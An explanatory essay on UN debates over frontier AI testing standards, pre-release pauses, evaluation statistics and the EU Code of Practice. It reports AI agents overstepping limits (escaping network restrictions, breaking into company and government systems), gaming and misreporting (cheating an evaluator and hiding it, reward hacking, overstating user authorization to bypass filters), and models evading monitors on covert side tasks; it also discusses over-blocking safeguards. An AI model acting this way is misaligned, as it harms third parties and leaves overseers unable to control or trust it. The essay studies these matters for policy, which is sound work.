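# Global AI testing standards and pre-release safety pauses: the proposals made at the UN and why some governments resist them

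## How frontier AI testing reached the UN Security Council

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Its developer tests it to see how well it works and to look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Pre-deployment testing is the testing done before the model reaches users outside the company. It raises awkward questions about who should run the tests, what result should count as acceptable, and whether a bad result should delay a release.

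The United Nations Security Council took up those questions on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked governments for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for evaluation systems that would let states assess those abilities themselves. At the same meeting, the United States argued against any new global governance structure.

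Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes an AI agent as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for questions or instructions. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The UN's scientific advisers, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, define it in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Because it includes the word "reliably", the panel's definition arguably covers a case in which operators stopped an agent once, late and by luck, which the first definition excludes.

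### The Council's first three meetings on AI

The Security Council has fifteen members and is responsible for maintaining international peace and security. If it determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter that something threatens the peace, it can order measures, including sanctions, that bind every member state. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The United States and China, which lead AI development, can therefore each block any binding Council decision about AI.

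The Security Council's presidency rotates every month, and the country that holds it can pick a theme for a high-level meeting. The Council has come to discuss AI because countries interested in the subject chose it when they held the presidency.

Britain went first, on 18 July 2023. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly spoke mostly about how people might use AI to spread disinformation, make decisions to kill on the battlefield, or seek weapons of mass destruction. He wanted AI to be "safe and predictable by design". He proposed no tests, but pointed to an AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn.

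The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* lists Secretary of State Antony Blinken as chair and AI experts among the speakers. Between the first and second formal meetings, members also used the Arria formula, which lets them meet informally outside the Council's official meetings. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) mentions one such meeting, organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023, on subjects including AI and hate speech. More than two years after Cleverly's speech, that forecast still described the Council as having only recently begun to explore AI.

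South Korea followed with an open debate on 24 September 2025, chaired by President Lee Jae Myung and attended by many presidents and prime ministers. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global regulation, protection of information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Many delegations raised similar concerns. The United Nations' summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, reports that Slovenia's president worried about algorithms and armed drones without a conscience, and Somalia's president about digital colonialism.

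Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, told the Council that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, perhaps ten, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. He said three risks belonged on the Council's agenda: malicious use, the concentration of power and loss of control. He also raised the need for verification, which has since become a central issue. Countries may not trust one another, so any agreement between them would need technology to check that a state or developer has kept a promise, rather than taking its word for it.

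In response, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He delivered much the same message a year later.

The Council as a whole did not produce anything on the subject that winter either. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international peace and security on 31 December 2025, at the end of its two-year term. Four of the Council's fifteen members signed it: Slovenia, Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member of the four.

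### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat and none has a veto, acted faster. On 26 August 2025 it passed a resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members from all regions. The General Assembly appointed them, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Its first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Each year the panel writes a report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can add short thematic briefs on urgent issues.

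The panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, which leaves out much of what the Council discussed in its first three meetings on AI. Its reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments what the evidence shows about a danger and how other industries deal with similar ones, but it cannot tell them to adopt a rule. It has no power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

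The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, cannot keep pace with models' growing capabilities. The panel also said that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. People who propose testing models before release are trying to get some of that evidence early.

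Governments are supposed to discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue. Guterres presented the panel and the Dialogue together as a way to connect science with policy and include every country in the discussion. The General Assembly held an opening session on 25 September 2025, the day after the South Korean debate, and scheduled the first full Dialogue for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The second will be in New York in May 2027 and will start from the panel's next annual report. The Dialogue can help governments move towards a common position, but its discussions place no legal duty on states or companies.

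### The incidents of 2026

In the same month as the Geneva meeting, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past restrictions on their network access, communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open-source AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers and reports its own findings. The agents took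 about 17,600 actions over five days in the July break-in, according to Hugging Face's forensic timeline, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, together with a technical report. The account treats the episode as a problem of training as well as security. Its topics include reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route the developer did not intend), difficult tasks that offered the agents no safe exit, and how far the company's safeguards extended to internal evaluations. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that the models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

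Besides the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in an earlier one in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a further set that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This search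 found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four incidents to a misconfiguration in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

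In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incident to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A separate case supports the view that the models were partly at fault. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration cannot explain those actions.

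The Hugging Face break-in and all five Claude cases happened while somebody was testing a model, so a testing standard that takes effect only when a company puts a model on the market would not have prevented them. Anthropic's fourth case also lends some support to outside review, since it came to light only because the company was preparing material for somebody else to look at.

On the stricter definition, the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face was not loss of control, because the activity did stop. The panel presented it as an unusually clear warning, from outside the laboratory, about one way in which people might lose control of AI, and declined to estimate how likely or how near a severe case might be. Bengio was blunter in the panel's press release. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, was able to act on that goal and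 met nothing in its surroundings to prevent it, and he said that a real system had met all three conditions this summer.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel's brief treats the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and so presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery that needs a technical fix. They would rather rely on ordinary corporate liability. The criticism has some force, given the warnings that OpenAI missed. It is also a little unfair to the panel, which named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson before raising what it considered the graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The two readings are compatible but point to different remedies.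 A government that sees corporate negligence will turn first to liability and security rules, while one that sees an unsolved problem in training has more reason to want tests of the model itself.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council presidency that September and convened a ministerial-level briefing titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control.

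France had to explain why frontier AI testing was the Council's business, since no armed conflict had arisen over AI. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. By that reasoning, the subject is closely related to the spread of weapons, which the Council has dealt with for decades.

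The timing helped because it was the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when heads of state and government come to New York. Of the 194 statements in the General Debate, 128 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, and that same week, a group of national leaders had called for control of frontier AI.

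Four people briefed the Council. Bengio spoke first and Altman second, the order a French official had given The Brussels Times the day before (*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video.

Bengio's speech was the most demanding of the four (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He argued that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. He called for compulsory liability insurance and for licensing, under which a developer may not train or release a model without official permission. He also asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a common mechanism for reporting them. These were his own proposals, and the panel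 he co-chairs may not prescribe policy. Its brief on the Hugging Face incident reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

Altman and Amodei both warned that humans could lose control of AI and asked for international standards. Delangue's company was the victim of the summer's best-known incident. He told the Council that it had been attacked by AI and had defended itself with a Chinese AI model, because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) took the remark as a sign of how far Chinese AI products have spread. The remark also shows that safeguards meant to stop a model from helping intruders may stop it from helping defenders too, a problem that a testing standard would have to take into account.

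The governments then took several different positions on regulation. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the companies that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and he wanted a single set of global standards. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Kratsios, for the United States, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology, promoted open-source models, and warned against exclusive technology blocs that force others to take sides. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, urged quick action, warning that hesitation could lead to catastrophe.

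*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) describes a briefing with a day of speeches but no vote or agreed text. Three weeks earlier, on 2 September, Council members had held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that this subject is an easier place for the Council to begin. Even a more willing Council would have had trouble agreeing on a text at the briefing, because it has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks and no settled view of when AI would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. Its permanent members also do not agree enough to create a dedicated body or agenda item. *Aware but Unwired* still sees some value in the debates, because when states repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" often enough, in the Council and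 elsewhere, the contrary position becomes harder to defend, and the phrase may one day appear in a treaty.

For now, the practical work has moved to smaller groups of governments. Miliband promised to make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027. Chinese President Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington as the Council met, and the US and China had been discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been excluded.

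## What a testing standard would specify

The common standards that Altman asked for at the Security Council would have to settle a good deal before anyone ran a test. A testing standard is an agreed specification of what to test in a model, how to test it, what to report and what result counts as acceptable. In practice, that comes to seven decisions:

- the hazard, such as biological weapons, hacking or loss of control
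- the tasks that stand in for the hazard, since nobody can test the real thing
- the tools, time and effort that the model gets
- the comparison group, meaning the people or older software against which testers measure the model
- the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers a stated duty, such as stronger safeguards
- the test of the safeguards themselves
- the report, including who receives it

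Each choice can change the verdict on the same model. Some of the most detailed public examples come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model may be able to break into a server but rarely try to unprompted, and a filter may block the attempt when a user requests one. Testers therefore need to test more than one version of the model to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards hold.

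Testers remove a model's safeguards to measure its capability, because scores don't distinguish a refusal from an inability. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. Most of the human testers in its biology tests used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual safeguards against harmful requests but still occasionally refused.

Propensity is what a model does when nobody is pushing it. Before release, Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour and monitored its use inside the company. Monitoring showed the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). Such figures are harder to trust than capability scores because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

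Developers need to test safeguards on the version the public will use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters, but Fable has stricter filters. One filter uses the model's internal activity to flag traffic that looks related to hacking, and a second model helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does, even though Mythos, with the same parameters, was the strongest hacking model it had released by then. A rule to "test the model" would leave open which of those findings counts, so a standard should require both. The unfiltered result is the one that matters if somebody steals the parameters or finds a way round the safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

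Filters can also fail by blocking too much, as Delangue's experience at Hugging Face showed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. If a standard counted only the harmful requests that got through, a developer could pass it by blocking every question about biology. Testers therefore also need a set of harmless requests, and the standard needs to limit how many of them the filter may block.

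### What a clean test result can show

Suppose an evaluator tries a safeguard 300 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* tries without a failure is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

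If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a million uses a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day. The actual number may be far lower, or even zero, but ruling out more than one failure a day would take about three million clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one independent run than to 300. Attackers are not representative users, because they search for a wording that works and then reuse it. A developer can also unintentionally invalidate the statistics by fixing whatever failed and repeating the same 300 runs until they all pass. A standard would need to require new tasks for each retest and a record of the failed attempts.

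Rare behaviour is particularly hard to catch in testing. If a model misbehaves in 0.01% of its outputs, a tester has about a 3% chance of seeing it even once in 300 runs, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. Some of the evidence about how a model tends to behave will therefore have to come from monitoring its use, starting with its use inside the company.

One verified break-in proves that a model is capable of breaking into a system, but even many failed attempts may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

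### Tasks, effort and comparison groups

Some hazards are fairly easy to turn into test tasks. Anthropic tested hacking by giving its models crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asking them to turn these into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, against 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so a 98% score does not mean a 98% chance of breaking into somebody's computer. A better model could hardly score higher, so the test is also nearly useless for measuring further improvement.

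Loss of control is harder to turn into tasks. In Anthropic's main scenario, people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and can pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. A test of the model alone will not measure heavy reliance or broad access, because these depend on how people use the model. Anthropic can, however, test the model's ability to hide what it is doing. In one such test, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed covert side tasks without detection about 22% of the time with its extended reasoning off, and about 14% with it on. Those figures depend on the monitor as much as on the model, and Anthropic had recently moved to a stronger monitor.

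A task can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never produce a functioning virus.

A test result should also state how much effort and resources went into producing it. ExploitBench, a hacking test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full attack. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 without prompting to continue, and 12.61 when the test software told it to keep going each time it stopped early. The gain was small, but so was the effort, and a hostile government could do much more.

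A standard would need to define the comparison group with the same care. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 against 57 people with strong skills in machine learning for biology on a task of designing RNA sequences. Its partner Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the human results, had told the people to spend no more than two to three hours. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Anthropic set two marks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score, and Mythos 5.1 passed the lower one for design. In a longer version, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours and the reports of earlier attempts. It dropped the human comparison because the people had had no such help.

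Expert ratings are also unreliable when there are only a few experts. Two chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, but a third gave it zero, the score for a model that offers nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Many tests of biological risk put questions to a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested people, to find out whether a model that does well on biology questions also helps a beginner do lab work.

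The study's 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked through 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. For each task, participants got a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

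Together, the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core steps: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

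The main result is weak evidence of safety because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

That limits which thresholds such a trial could support. Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's chance of completing the core steps. This trial could not have shown whether a model met that condition, because the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial better supports a looser limit, such as a tripling. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need roughly 500 people or more to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

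A threshold based on intermediate steps would use the data better, because it would count the progress of people who never finish. Somebody would still have to decide how much extra progress is dangerous, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. The results could also overstate the risk, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, or understate it, because people with more practice in using AI might have got more out of it.

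The result also went out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was under way, and the paper came out six months after the last session. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, just under ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. Eight weeks of laboratory work would have taken most of that time, leaving less than two weeks for recruitment and analysis. A regulator could not require a trial like this for every release unless releases became much less frequent. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and by late 2026 it offers little reassurance about current models. A finding of large benefits would have stayed relevant for longer, because newer models are usually more capable.

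I expect such trials to be most useful as an occasional check on cheaper tests. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, but those models did little to raise beginners' completion rates. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of that test, against an expert average of 0.221. Their trial is a good reason not to treat that gap as a measure of how much the model would help a novice.

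### Setting the capability threshold

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the few specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons.

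Anthropic was not sure that Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold but treated it as though it had. That decision triggered real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. Reaching a threshold can also trigger a delay.

The CB-2 decision rested much more on judgement. Mythos 5.1 had passed several of the thresholds Anthropic set as signs of notable capability, including those for virology questions, RNA design and predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic considers such automated tests necessary but insufficient. It kept the model below CB-2 because the human testers found that the model had few original ideas, was too optimistic about its plans and was prone to mistakes that only an expert would notice. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that the assessment depended heavily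 on labour-intensive tests with people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same decision about the next version but complained that outsiders could not tell how much higher the results would have had to be to change it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It was unclear whether 30 days, or a feasibility score of 6, would have changed the decision. The complaint is fair, because if a developer chooses the pass mark after seeing the result, outsiders cannot tell whether it judged carefully or picked a mark that suited it.

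Fixed numbers go out of date as models improve. Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revised thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for both revisions, but Anthropic is rewriting thresholds that it has to meet itself. A standard could partly address this by fixing the number before each round of tests and setting a date for revising it.

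A standard would also have to specify how to handle uncertainty near a threshold. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. In September, Anthropic reported no such doubling. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. If METR's estimate measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, whether the threshold was crossed depends on whether the central estimate or the upper end counts. A standard would have to specify which one in advance.

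### The EU's Code of Practice

Anthropic wrote its own thresholds, but the EU's AI Act requires it and other developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. This requirement has been binding since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that its AI Office can request information, test a model itself, require measures to reduce risk, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and keeps these powers for cases when those are not enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has already begun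 enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it has postponed those on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

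The Code is fairly specific about several elements of a test. It singles out four hazards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025): loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's full ability, and these must match what a likely attacker could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Independent evaluators must also assess the model unless the developer has shown that it is comparably safe to an existing one or could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

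The Code does not yet set a pass mark, the most important number for Altman's common standard. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and describes and justifies its choices in a safety framework. Two companies could therefore follow the Code, get the same test result and reach different decisions. Each signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. I think there is a reasonable case for regulating the procedure first while the science is this unsettled.

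The Code also has a gap in its requirements for testing during development, which is when the incidents of 2026 happened. Signatories must complete the full assessment before a model goes on the market. Earlier in development, they must run lighter tests at points they choose themselves, which need not meet the Code's detailed requirements for evaluations. The Code does require companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

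### The International Network's joint exercises

Governments have also been trying out tests together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects public bodies that study or test AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since concentrated on the science of evaluation.

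The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. This matters for a global standard because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The third exercise tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

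The exercises are meant to improve testing methods. They do not set a capability threshold or require anyone to act on a bad score, and the hazards they test for only partly overlap with those in the Code. A model could do well on tests for leaks and fraud and still help somebody make a weapon. The Network can contribute to the procedural part of a standard, such as agreement on how to run and report a test, so that laboratories in Singapore and London can compare results.

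UK AISI does not list the United States as a participant in the third exercise, but the country has stayed involved in the Network. In December 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted members and industry representatives in San Diego, where they reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the center, said the center would keep advocating for American interests and rigorous measurement in the Network. The US government rejects global rules for AI, but it can apparently still help to write the test methods.

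## The argument for common standards across countries

At the Security Council, Miliband relied on the companies' own warnings to argue that governments could not leave safety to them, according to Borenstein and Peltz. That is a good reason for governments to get involved. It does not show that they should do so together, since Britain could write its own tests and rules, and so could everybody else. The case for common standards needs four more premises:

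- harm from a model crosses borders
- results from different national tests cannot be compared
- a model released under the weakest rules is soon usable everywhere
- most states cannot test frontier models themselves

A government can accept some of these and reject others, and what it should share with other countries depends on which ones it accepts.

### Harm that crosses borders

Bengio told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua. Cleverly made the same point in 2023, saying that AI is not confined by national borders. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view. When an OpenAI agent got into a health statistics database in Australia, Australian officials were responsible for securing the database but had no say in how a company in California trained or supervised the agent.

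Still, harm that crosses borders doesn't always require common tests. Governments deal with ordinary computer crime mostly through police cooperation and shared warnings about software flaws, and they don't make every program pass an international test before release. Altman asked the Council for secure channels to share newly found vulnerabilities, and countries could set these up without agreeing on a common test.

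Such measures help only if somebody notices the danger while there is still time to repair the damage. That is usually the case with a browser flaw, but much less so with a contagious disease. The first premise therefore supports common tests for a fairly short list of hazards, where one country's mistake could badly hurt others and a late response would not help much.

States would not all choose the same risks to test for. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that when Guterres set out the risks unregulated AI poses to peace, at a Council debate on 24 November, he began with AI on the battlefield and AI-driven falsehoods. The developers' own tests concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. A government worried mainly about disinformation before an election would get little from a common test of virology skills.

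Amodei's answer was to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This would probably work for biology but probably not for harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers, because governments disagree about what counts as manipulation and some practise it. A common standard built this way would leave out hazards that some member countries consider urgent, and those countries would have to test for them on their own.

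### Results that cannot be compared

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. One national laboratory gives it a single try per task and reports a score of about 10%. Another gives it ten tries, counts any success, and reports about 65%, because the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 minus 0.9 to the power of 10. Both laboratories tested the same model competently, but a minister who read the two reports might conclude that they were about different models.

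The example assumes that the tries are independent, and the gap shrinks if the model keeps failing for the same reason. Extra effort sometimes makes little difference, as with Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, but a reader cannot know that without seeing results both with and without it.

It would help a lot if laboratories published their test settings, and this is much easier to agree on than a full standard. A minister could then see why two laboratories' scores might differ, but not what a model would have scored under the other laboratory's settings. To work that out, the laboratories would have to cooperate on method, either by sharing their raw results or by running the same few older models through both tests and using those scores to convert between the two scales.

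A more serious worry is that an error in a common standard would affect every country that uses it. If each national test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and three countries use fully independent tests, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they rely on a single run of one shared test, the chance is 20%. In practice, separate tests help less than this, because national laboratories read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. Separate tests also produce more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one of the three does so is about 27%, and someone then has to decide which result to accept.

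Countries can keep some of that protection if they agree on how to run and report a test but let each laboratory write its own secret tasks. Keeping the tasks secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. This arrangement would not protect against a mistake in the shared method, such as a rule that gives every model too little time. If a treaty had prescribed the DNA design test that Anthropic now plans to drop, every signatory would have had to keep using it until they all agreed on a replacement. A sensible standard would let laboratories add their own tests and require them to publish results that conflict with those of the common test.

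### Release under the weakest rules

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can undo its release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, cited such models to explain why national rules would not be enough. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech given at Imperial College London on 12 October, he said that the open distribution of increasingly capable models makes it "impossible to be an isolated island". However strict Britain's own law was, people there could still download a model that another country had allowed.

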